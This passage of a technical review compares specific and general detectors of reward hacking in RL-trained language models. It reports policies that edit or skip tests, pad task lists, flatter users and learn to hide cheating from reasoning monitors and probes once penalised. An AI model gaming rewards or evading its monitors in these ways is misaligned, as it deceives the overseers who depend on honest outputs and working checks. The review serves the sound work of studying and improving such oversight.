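The full framework combines the EST with two other detectors. Correlation tracking measures the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and raises an alarm when it falls much further than it did during a calibration period. A reasoning check looks for answers that become more accurate while the reasoning behind them becomes less valid.

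| Detector | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Specific | 0.534 |
| Format features, such as bullet points and headers | Specific | 0.565 |
| Probe | General | 0.651 |
| Disagreement between reward models | General | 0.687 |
| Correlation tracking | General, with human scores | 0.694 |
| Full framework | Combined | 0.734 |

Every general detector beat both specific monitors. The framework's lead over the length monitor doesn't seem to come only from where each threshold was set, because the framework caught more exploits and wrongly flagged fewer clean cases. About 205 of the 1,200 cases were exploits. With 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall, the framework caught about 154 of them and wrongly flagged about 61 clean cases. The length monitor, with 52.1% precision and 54.8% recall, caught about 112 and wrongly flagged about 103.

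But a single-feature monitor is bound to do badly on a mixture of exploits. If 40% of the exploits involved length, a perfect length monitor would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of only 0.57. The comparison therefore shows that watching length alone is not enough, which few developers would dispute. The study doesn't compare several specific monitors running together with one general detector, which would be more useful.

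The framework's advantage over correlation tracking is also small. The difference in F1 is 0.04, and the framework's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.03 across random seeds.

### Recall for different exploits

Akter and colleagues also built 150 examples each of confidently stated falsehoods, sycophantic agreement and fabricated citations. They call these exploits *stable* because they survive reformatting.

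| Exploit | EST | Correlation tracking | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format exploits | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident falsehoods | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Sycophantic agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Fabricated citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The pattern follows from how the EST works. If an answer cites a paper that doesn't exist, removing its bullet points leaves the false citation in place. A judge that missed the false citation before will still miss it, so the score barely changes. The EST's recall of 12% to 18% on these exploits is not far above its false positive rate of about 6% on clean answers. In practice, the EST is a specific monitor for a family of formatting tricks.

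Correlation tracking doesn't depend on how the policy exploits the judge. If the judge keeps giving high scores to answers that people rate poorly, the correlation between its scores and human ratings falls. With GPT-4 as the judge for summaries, this correlation dropped from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth.

However, the method needs new human scores, because its correlation with human scores can't be updated without them. Akter and colleagues say their system needs no human labels after calibration except for occasional audits and recalibration, but in their experiments they had human labels from all ten checkpoints.

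By a rough calculation, tracking the correlation over ten checkpoints would take about 1,000 human scores. In the run with GPT-4, the alarm went off after the correlation had fallen from 0.84 to 0.69. With 100 human-scored answers at each checkpoint, that fall is about 2.5 standard errors, and with fewer it would be hard to distinguish from chance. A developer with 1,000 human scores could also check directly whether people still prefer the new answers. Correlation tracking is therefore closer to measuring the true reward than to an alarm that needs few labels and prompts such a measurement.

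It is also unclear how correlation tracking can have a recall for individual answers. A correlation describes a set of answers, so the detector needs a rule for choosing which answers in a suspicious set to flag. Flagging all of them would catch every exploit in the set but also wrongly flag every honest answer.

The combined framework improves on its better component by only 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points for each exploit. Its main benefit is breadth, since it has at least 70% recall on all four exploits, which helps a developer who doesn't know which one will appear. A narrower tool might do better on a known exploit. For example, a program that looks up each cited paper should find most fabricated citations without human scores, although Akter and colleagues did not test one.

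### Conflicts in the reported figures

Several of the paper's numbers are inconsistent, and either the F1 or the AUROC is probably wrong. The scores of 0.734 and 0.534 appear as F1 in the main comparison and as AUROC in a separate comparison of the EST with answer length. An AUROC of 0.534 is barely better than guessing, but an F1 of 0.534 is respectable when only 17.1% of cases are exploits, because flagging every case would score 0.29. A length monitor with a recall of 54.8% and a false positive rate of about 10% would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.72.

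The paper gives the overall F1 as 0.763 in some places and 0.734 in others. The higher figure matches the result for summaries judged by GPT-4, as do the precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% in the abstract. The average F1 across all 32 combinations of task, model, training method and judge is about 0.744, so 0.763 looks like one good result presented as the overall F1.

The reported alarm times also conflict with the monitoring protocol, which reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them. Akter and colleagues report alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4. Without knowing which procedure they used, readers can't easily assess their claim that the system raises an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people notice a decline.

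The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for the EST on 2,156 episodes from games and other simulated control tasks. Shihab and colleagues, the same three researchers, had reported the same results in July 2025 for a suite of six detectors that track signals such as the ratio of proxy to true reward and unusual sequences of actions. None of those detectors perturbs anything, so the figures aren't evidence for the perturbation test.

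The contrast between format exploits and stable ones is more believable than the exact scores because it follows from the test's design. The ranking of detectors in the main comparison needs independent replication.

### Two rules against a language model

Kezendirane's study compares a specific check with language model monitors more cleanly. But its agents worked towards a simple score, the share of listed orders marked complete, so the results bear on detection in general rather than on learned rewards.

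The specific check is a short program with one rule for each of two tricks. It raises an alarm if the agent removes a required order that is still unresolved or marks an order complete without an entry that cites that order's own delivery records.

Kezendirane labelled the episodes by replaying every action in a fresh copy of the simulator, then undoing each trick in the final state to see whether the score changed. In the two scripted episodes with six orders, restoring the three orders the first agent deleted lowers its score from 1.0 to 0.5, while the honest agent's score stays at 1.0 because it used no trick to undo. This method separates exploitation from honest failure far more precisely than human judgements of prose could.

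On the same 60 episodes that the language models judged, the two rules caught all 14 exploit attempts and flagged one of the 35 honest failures. In the planned main test, Gemini also had one false alarm but caught only nine attempts. Its AUROC for separating exploit attempts from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93), compared with 0.98 for the rules.

The rules had a large built-in advantage because they implement the same two conditions that define an exploit attempt in the labels. Kezendirane therefore treats them as a reference point rather than a competitor. Their success shows that a developer who knows an exploit can sometimes turn its definition into an almost perfect detector. This worked because the simulator logged every action. By contrast, if a policy adds a needless heading to a letter, no log entry shows that the heading was needless.

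### An exploit that the rules did not cover

Kezendirane kept one exploit out of the rules and all the prompts. In *scope padding*, the agent adds orders that nobody asked for and completes them. If it has finished two of four required orders, its score is 2/4, or 50%. Adding and completing two extra orders raises the score to 4/6, or 67%, without any progress on the task.

As expected, the rules flagged none of the scripted padding episodes. Gemini also flagged none, first in a set of five and then in a new set of 25. Its true detection rate could still be as high as 13%, given the result on the 25 episodes, but even that would be too low to make it a dependable backup for the rules.

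In 16 of its 20 judgements on the first set, Gemini accurately described the agent's extra work but classed the episode as an unfinished task. In the second set, a keyword search found the extra work mentioned in 82 of 100 explanations.

Gemini was following instructions when it excused the padding under the prompt that named the two known tricks. But it also excused the padding under the prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score, a definition that clearly covers padding. It had the relevant facts but did not work out how extra orders affect a completion percentage. Asking the monitor to recalculate the score without the suspicious action might help, though Kezendirane has not tested this.

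With the full log and the prompt that named the two known tricks, the smaller monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all five padding episodes in the first set and all 25 in the second. It flagged none of the 25 honest failures that Kezendirane had scripted for comparison. Taken alone, these results suggest that the monitor could reliably detect an exploit it had never seen.

But its explanations were false. For all 25 episodes in the second set, it claimed that the agent had removed required orders from the list, when the agent had only added some. It seems to have noticed that the list changed but mistaken additions for removals. This mistake was hard to detect using the honest episodes, because the agents in them made ordinary errors and didn't change the list. The detector might well have also flagged an honest agent that added an order for a legitimate reason.

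Other results suggest that the monitor was not identifying the exploit itself. When Kezendirane gave it a summary of relevant changes along with the log, it still flagged all 25 padding episodes, but now also flagged 15 of the 25 honest ones. On unscripted episodes from another small agent, with the same prompt and the full log, it flagged 46% of honest failures and 34% of honest successes. In nearly all of those failures the score was lower than the agent's real progress, so an inflated score can't explain the alarms.

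An alarm with a wrong explanation can still be useful if someone checks the episode. But a reviewer who looked for deleted orders, found none and closed the case would miss the padding. A developer should therefore test both the alarms and the explanations on episodes in which the exploit is known.

A developer who knows about padding could easily catch it with a third rule that flags orders outside the original task. But neither the existing rules nor Gemini's alarms would have revealed the need for that rule. Gemini's written descriptions might have, if someone had read them.

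### Answers over the word limit

Yan and Hewitt's length task rewarded answers for exceeding the word limit in the prompt. A general detector missed this exploit, though simple code could find it. After 120 training steps, all three models trained with this reward exceeded the limit essentially every time, while control models trained to respect the limit never did.

Some answers were three times as long as the limit, even though the reasoning before them was mainly about how to stay within it. The language model monitor mostly failed to detect this. It scored 0.31, 0.23 and 0.08 for the three models on the study's combined measure of catching exploits and avoiding false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

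A word count would have caught these exploits. This is an inference, because Yan and Hewitt didn't test one as a detector, but they used a word count to label the exploits, so the same count would match the labels by definition. As with Kezendirane's two rules, the specific monitor does better because the exploit has an exact definition that code can check.

The gap has more to do with the evidence each detector had than with the type of detector. The word count is computed from the answer, which the monitor never saw. A language model shown an answer three times too long would probably notice the length too. Using a stronger monitor did not make up for the missing evidence. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the study's two measures of monitoring by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average across all tasks.

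Preference training seldom includes an explicit word limit, so Yan and Hewitt also tested a variant closer to normal practice. They removed the limit from the prompt but kept rewarding answers that exceeded it. The models still exceeded the hidden limit 89% of the time on average, and the monitor's average score was 0.19, about the same as the earlier 0.21.

The monitor did better on one model, gpt-oss-120b, where the score rose from 0.23 to 0.37. That model's reasoning listed many topics to cover, from which the monitor predicted a long answer. In this variant, a developer who didn't know the hidden limit couldn't compare word counts with it, and would need the baseline and quality check of an ordinary length monitor.

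The study's judging task also has a simple specific monitor. The policy divided one point between Gemini's response and Claude's, and training rewarded it for giving 0.9 to Gemini's. The language model monitor missed this because the policy's reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written each response. Averaging the policy's scores for each company's model would expose the bias within a few dozen pairs, but a developer who didn't already suspect favouritism would have little reason to group the scores that way.

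### Comparing the two kinds fairly

In these experiments, checks aimed at a known, measurable exploit did at least as well as broader detectors. The EST found 76.4% of format exploits, compared with 48.2% for correlation tracking, and two rules outperformed Gemini on the exploits they were written to detect. The same checks found little or nothing outside their targets.

The broader detectors were not reliably better there. Correlation tracking found about 70% of the stable exploits, but it relied on human scores. Gemini missed scope padding completely, and the monitor that read only reasoning missed most of the overlong answers. A general detector has no fixed target, but it can catch an exploit only if its evidence shows the exploit and it interprets that evidence correctly.

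None of the studies compares the options that most developers choose between. Such a comparison would require a policy trained against a learned reward model, a set of specific monitors for the reward model's known biases, and a language model that reads the same answers and looks for any exploit. Akter and colleagues come closest, but their main comparison has no such language model and tests each single-feature monitor alone. Kezendirane's agents had no learned reward, and Yan and Hewitt's rewards were formulas. The studies also don't measure how much human time each kind of alarm takes to investigate.

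Such a test would have to hold the specific monitors, taken together, to the same false positive rate as the general detector. If a developer runs ten specific monitors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag a clean answer 9.6% of the time. A general detector set to flag 5% of clean answers would then seem to miss more exploits partly because its threshold was stricter. To match that 5% rate, the developer would have to set each monitor's false positive rate to about 0.5%.

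In practice the combined rate will be lower than this calculation suggests because the errors will overlap, since a long honest answer often has more headings and bullet points too. In a small example from Kezendirane's results, the rules and Gemini each flagged one honest failure. A detector combining them caught all 14 known exploits and still flagged only one honest failure, so the rules and Gemini had apparently flagged the same episode. A developer can measure the overlap by running every monitor on the same set of clean answers and counting how many set off at least one alarm.

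## What happens to each detector when the exploit changes

The tests described so far used fixed sets of cases. During training, exploits change, and a detector that did well on earlier cases may do badly on later ones. Four kinds of change matter:

- The policy finds a new exploit unaided.
- The developer penalises a known exploit, and another takes its place.
- The developer adds the detector's output to the training reward.
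- The developer retrains the reward model.

### The policy finds a new exploit

A specific monitor should miss a new exploit unless the exploit also changes the feature the monitor measures. A general detector should catch the new exploit if the evidence available to the detector shows it. In Kezendirane's test with a held-out exploit, the rules and the Gemini monitor both missed the exploit.

A monitor at OpenAI did much better on coding tasks, where test programs supplied the reward. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o to look for signs of hacking, or of skipping tests without doing the work, while OpenAI trained what was then its most advanced reasoning model. The model being trained found two exploits that spread to nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had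 run, and the other caused tests to be skipped.

| Monitor's input | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because they count an alarm on any other exploit as false.

Baker and colleagues calculated these figures with a simple text search for each exploit. Each search was an excellent specific monitor, but nobody could have written it before the exploit was known. GPT-4o and the researchers detected the early exits at the same time, but GPT-4o detected the skipped tests first, though its prompt's mention of skipping tests may have helped. It also caught rarer exploits that worked only on particular problems, such as placeholder code where the tests were weak. GPT-4o's recall on exploits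 that nobody noticed is unknown.

This success depended heavily on the policy writing down what it was doing. The policies that Yan and Hewitt trained to exceed word limits rarely wrote this down.

A detector can also fail on a familiar kind of exploit if the cases that arise during RL differ from those used to build the detector. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a probe to detect invented facts. The probe caught 68% of the cases in its training data, but only about 30% of the cases that appeared when a policy began inventing facts to earn reward. Evasion may explain some of this drop, because the probe's alarms also affected the policy's training.

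Detection can also depend on which tasks the policy cheats on. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested monitors on coding problems after reinforcement learning had taught several models to cheat. With the reasoning hidden, one monitor caught 86% of the cheating by gpt-oss-20b and 61% of the cheating by models trained to have a particular character. Most of the gap came from the models cheating on different problems. The researchers set each threshold to flag 2% of honest solutions written before this training. They had 187 such solutions for these problems, so the threshold depended on about four of them.

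Training a detector on varied data helps only partly. The detector that Quan and colleagues fine-tuned got worse on the held-out dataset with many of the style exploits.

### Another exploit replaces the one penalised

If a developer penalises long answers, a length monitor should show answers getting shorter, but it can't show whether the policy has begun to exploit something else. Monitors for other features will detect the new exploit if one of them covers it, and a general detector should detect it even if none does.

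In their length-penalty experiment, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from a public reward model's score, with four runs at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

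Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor the rate at which the policy gave in to users' mistaken suggestions changed by a statistically significant amount. Even a confidence monitor might have missed the problem, because average confidence rose by only four points. Comparing confidence with accuracy, which fell by fifteen points, would have revealed it.

The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, but weaker evidence that overconfidence was a replacement exploit. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models favour confident answers. But shorter answers may also be less accurate because they leave less space for reasoning. The experiment also didn't include a general detector, so it doesn't show whether one would have flagged the change.

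A correction can cause such side effects even if it works exactly as intended. Suppose the features of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ then has the same covariance, but its averages have moved by $\Sigma g/\beta$, where $g$ holds the weights. If the developer removes the weight $g_1$ on length, the average of feature $j$ changes by

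$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\Sigma_{j1}\, g_1}{\beta}$$

Suppose length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 and their covariance is −0.4, so longer answers tend to sound less confident. With $g_1 = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, removing the reward for length makes answers shorter by 0.5 standard deviations and raises confidence by 0.2. If the covariance were +0.4, confidence would fall by 0.2 instead. The side effect therefore depends on the starting policy, so a test set of answers written by other models may not reveal it.

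Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result. They classify a correction by what happens to the policy trained afterwards. Leaving out cases in which the true reward stays the same, there are four outcomes:

| True reward | Other exploit features stay the same | Another exploit feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

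They then construct four starting policies for which the same correction to the same reward model leads to these four outcomes. The test answers and their scores are identical in all four cases, so a developer cannot distinguish the outcomes using any statistic calculated from them, even if the developer knows the true reward of every test answer. The developer can distinguish them by measuring the trained policies' own answers, if they track the right features.

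In one of their retests, a published length correction looked effective on a standard check that can mislead. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. The correlation within prompts matters more for training because a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt.

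Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve reported that the trained policy had improved but did not track a stated set of other features. None measured the trained policy's confidence.

They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Sycophantic answers can, unexpectedly, be shorter than others. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore increase sycophancy, although it did not measurably do so in their training runs. Such a set of monitors can rule out substitution only among the features it tracks.

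### The detector becomes part of the reward

A developer may want to use a good detector to discourage exploitation as well as report it. If $D(y)$ is 1 when the detector flags an answer and 0 otherwise, a penalty of weight $\lambda$ changes the score to

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon - \lambda D(y)$$

The policy can now get more reward either by exploiting less or by exploiting in ways the detector misses. A specific monitor that counts words should still count correctly, but the policy may switch to a different exploit. A probe or language model used as a detector makes systematic mistakes, and training can reinforce the answers that trigger them.

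Baker and colleagues observed both effects in a second coding experiment with a less advanced model. They told the model not to edit the tests but didn't prevent it from doing so, and counted an episode as cheating if the program passed only because the tests had been changed. GPT-4o monitored only the model's reasoning. When its verdict was not part of the reward, its recall approached 100% by the middle of training.

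Rewarding the policy only when it passed the tests without setting off the monitor made it cheat less and solve more problems honestly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. A developer without an independent measure of cheating would have seen the alarms disappear and could easily have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

Early in training, the penalty brought only benefits. Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter, letting the policy make up to 32 attempts and taking the first one that passed. This kept the cheating rate low for the policy trained without the monitor, but by the middle of training that policy often used up all 32 attempts without producing an acceptable answer. For the policy trained with the monitor, cheating among the accepted answers rose quickly from about a quarter of the way through training.

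A reasoning monitor may become less effective even if developers keep it out of the reward. Wong and colleagues cite later work by Drori and colleagues suggesting that penalties from a monitor that sees only outputs can also make reasoning less revealing. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that if developers repair only the flaws a monitor finds, training may gradually favour exploits it misses, though they had not seen this happen.

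### Three tasks with probes and judges in the reward

Wong and colleagues tested how a detector's design affects evasion. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks, with ten runs per setting. The model wrote no reasoning, so the language model judges saw only its answers.

| Task | Reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the tests |
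| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the answer is otherwise wrong | Sycophancy |
| Biography | Number of facts, share that are true, and a quality score from an LLM judge | Inventing facts |

The medical chat reward imitates a biased judge, and the biography reward includes a real one, so these two tasks are closer to preference training than coding is. However, most of the detailed comparisons use coding.

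Wong and colleagues trained a probe on data from other tasks and gave a language model judge only a general description of reward hacking. In coding tasks, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe or the judge raised an alarm, but most runs still ended in exploitation.

They compared these detectors with simulated ones, made by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Simulated detectors with 90% or 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. This is because the policy can learn patterns in a real detector's mistakes, but not in random ones.

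The reward values show how accurate a penalty has to be. An answer that passes the tests earns 3.5 points, and Wong and colleagues' figures are consistent with a penalty of 3. If the detector has a recall of $R$, an exploit earns an average of $3.5 - 3R$. An honest policy that solves 35% of the problems earns an average of 1.55 before penalties, which a false positive rate of $f$ reduces to $1.55 - 3f$. With 90% recall and 10% false positives, exploiting earns 0.8 and honest work earns 1.25. With 5% false positives, exploiting earns more than honest work once recall falls below 70%. This is a rough guide, because the share of problems the policy can solve changes during training.

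Recall can fall sharply. In three training runs with a penalty from one language model judge, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three judges from other developers, which were not used in training, dropped by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A second judge kept out of the reward therefore provides only partly independent evidence.

A judge's accuracy before training did not predict how much accuracy it would lose once the policy trained against it. Four language models performed about equally on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones tended to lose less. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 worse.

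### Why a probe loses accuracy

A probe can lose accuracy in two ways. The policy may come to favour exploits that the probe already scored low, or its activations may change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues measured the second effect, *representation drift*, by scoring each answer with the trained policy's activations and subtracting its score with the starting policy's. If the trained policy's activations give 0.5 and the starting policy's give 0.8, the drift is −0.3. In their runs, the policy first exploited the probe's existing weaknesses, and drift followed once exploitation was common.

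They report that an ordinary penalty was enough to cause drift, contrary to earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues. The disagreement may partly be about what causes the drift. The penalty may reward activations that the probe doesn't recognise, or training on many successful exploits may change how the model represents exploitation, perhaps as a normal way of doing the task rather than as cheating. If the second explanation is right, some drift should occur even without a penalty, so a probe that is not used in the reward could also lose accuracy.

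Some of Wong and colleagues' results favour the first explanation. They also tried *screening*, which drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. With a probe, screening produced no drift, even though some policies still learned to exploit the tests. This isn't conclusive, because the probe already gave low scores to the exploits that got through, which left less room for drift. With language model judges, screening had no advantage over penalties.

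A probe trained on the exploit itself did better. Wong and colleagues built one from three runs without a detector, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs ended in exploitation or showed drift. In seven other runs that differed mainly in the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed exploitation, but the average drift was −0.32, compared with −0.24 for the probe trained on other tasks. A detector trained on a known exploit could therefore still lose accuracy under small changes in training.

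A developer can avoid drift by running the probe on a frozen copy of the starting policy, whose activations for a given text never change. This takes extra compute, and the policy can still learn to write exploits that the probe misses.

### Setting the strength of the penalty

If the penalty is too weak, exploitation still increases the policy's total reward, but strengthening the penalty also increases the reward gained by evading the detector. Wong and colleagues measured the ratio of the average penalty in the first 20 steps to the rest of the reward. When this ratio was higher, fewer runs ended in exploitation (a correlation of −0.65), but probes drifted somewhat more. When they made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled its weight, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers.

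The researchers then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks by lowering the alarm threshold, adding easier prompts, and using either a more capable judge or screening with a probe. In medical chat, the improved probe reduced sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points and the improved judge by 23.2, compared with no detector. The probe setup reduced performance by 1.2 points, while the judge setup had no effect on it. In biographies, the improved judge reduced exploitation by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. A judge without these improvements had made no difference there.

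These results are encouraging, but the ICML 2026 abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* overstates them by claiming that exploitation fell to 0%. The later text claims only that some setups returned exploitation to its level before training, which was above zero in medical chat. The researchers could also check each design against known labels, which a developer facing an unknown exploit could not do.

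### The developer retrains the reward model

Retraining the reward model can remove the reward for an old exploit and create a reward for a new one. A monitor that counts words will still work, but the developer has to remeasure how strongly the new model rewards length. Detectors that use the reward model's internal signals, such as latent outliers, need a new reference set and threshold. A language model that reads answers needs no such adjustment, though its accuracy may change if the policy adopts different exploits.

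*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of retraining. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model and optimised a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxy models had 70 million, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

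The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, while in the fourth it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth, whichever design the researchers used.

Keeping the preference data from every round gave better results than using only the latest data. The choice of starting policy mattered more, and restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied. A better reward model may therefore fail to correct a policy that has already overoptimised.

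Their main results don't track any specific exploit, such as length, so they don't show whether old exploits return. Old exploits seem most likely to return when a developer discards earlier preference data, because the new reward model may never be trained on examples in which people rejected them. Developers can check for this by keeping the counterfactual pairs for each past exploit and scoring them with every new reward model. They should also keep the old monitors running.

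Resetting a monitor's baseline each round can hide slow growth. Suppose a length monitor raises an alarm when answers become more than 20% longer than they were at the start of the round. If each round continues from the last and answers grow by 19% every time, their length doubles in four rounds without an alarm. Comparing them with the original policy's answers would raise an alarm in the second round.

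### Do general detectors last longer?

General detectors have a clear advantage when exploits change because their instructions don't become obsolete. OpenAI's monitor caught exploits that nobody had described to it in detail, which a text search could not have done. But that evidence comes from coding tasks in which the model openly stated its reasoning, and nobody has run a comparable long-term test on exploits of learned reward models.

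A specific monitor's failures are easier to anticipate, because the developer can read the list of features it checks and see what is missing. A general detector has no such list, and a fall in its alarms can mean either that exploitation has decreased or that the detector is missing it. In this invented example, each checkpoint has 1,000 answers and the false positive rate is always 5%.

| Checkpoint | Exploits | Recall | Exploits flagged | Clean answers flagged | Total alarms |
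|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 300 | 90% | 270 | 35 | 305 |
| Later, if exploitation has nearly stopped | 18 | 90% | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Later, if the detector has stopped working | 300 | 10% | 30 | 35 | 65 |

The alarm count is the same in both later cases, so it can't show whether the detector has stopped working or exploitation has nearly stopped. Having people label 50 randomly chosen answers that the detector did not flag would probably settle this. They would find about 14 exploits in the first case and most likely none in the second. Retesting the detector on its original examples might not help, since it could still recognise those while missing the exploits the policy now uses.

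Specific monitors can fail in the same hidden way if they are learned. Wong and colleagues' probe targeted a single exploit and still drifted in new runs. A language model that labels flattery or vagueness could also lose accuracy as the policy changes. By contrast, a word count always measures length correctly, even when the policy no longer exploits length.

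## Finding exploits that no monitor covers

A rise in complaints, a drop in human ratings or a general detector's alarm can show that a policy has got worse, but not how. OpenAI, for example, uses language models to review conversations with its models. It found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its published rules for model behaviour. A signal like this helps a developer choose which conversations to read. The developer still has to work out which feature the scorer is rewarding in order to correct the problem or build a monitor for it.

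### From an unexplained alarm to a new monitor

A developer can do this in five steps:

1. Sample ten answers from the current policy to each of several hundred prompts, and set aside the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
2. Sample answers to the same prompts from an early checkpoint and compare them with the current ones.
3. State a candidate feature precisely enough that two readers would agree on which answers have it.
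4. Test the feature with counterfactual pairs on new prompts. Measure whether adding it raises the proxy reward, and whether people prefer the version that has it.
5. If the reward rises and people don't prefer that version, add a monitor for the feature to the list, with a baseline, an alarm threshold and a date for review.

As these invented figures illustrate, a developer needs to look at the highest-scoring answers to see what the scorer favours, and also make a comparison with the early checkpoint to see what training has changed.

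| Candidate feature | Early answers | Current answers | Highest-scoring current answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from an unnamed expert | 3% | 21% | 46% |
| Closing offer of more help | 20% | 65% | 64% |
| Numbered steps | 40% | 41% | 60% |

The quotations are the strongest candidate, because the policy now writes them more often and they are most common in the answers that score best. Closing offers have also become more common, but they don't seem to raise the score, so they may be a side effect of something else. Numbered steps score well, but the policy isn't using them more often. They may be worth watching if people don't like them.

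Step 4 needs new prompts because anyone who searches hundreds of answers for patterns will find some by chance. A language model can do much of the reading in steps 2 and 3, as the agent that compares checkpoints for rubric-based training does.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

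According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user votes probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers.

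Offline tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. The company released the update because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

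The user trial was a weak check on this update because its measure of success shared a bias with the reward. OpenAI says such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If votes favour agreeable answers, a model trained partly on votes can do well in the trial by becoming more agreeable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the rollback, similarly blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

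The expert testers acted as a general detector. They noticed a change but did not identify it, and nobody measured it before the release. Comparing the old and new models on a few hundred prompts in which the user describes a bad plan might have been enough. Sycophancy was already a well-known exploit, so OpenAI only had to measure it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

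### Tracing a word to its reward

OpenAI took months to explain a more obscure habit. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how its models came to use goblins and gremlins so often in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but the increase did not seem especially alarming.

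Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where they appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were about 78 times as common with this personality as without it.

OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had made no difference, the expected figure would be near 50%.

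This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Counterfactual pairs would have separated the effect of the word from that of the playful tone, but the comparison was still enough to identify which reward to remove.

The habit also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this to the reuse of answers containing the words as fine-tuning data, which made later models more likely to write them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. A monitor that ran only on Nerdy conversations would have missed the spread.

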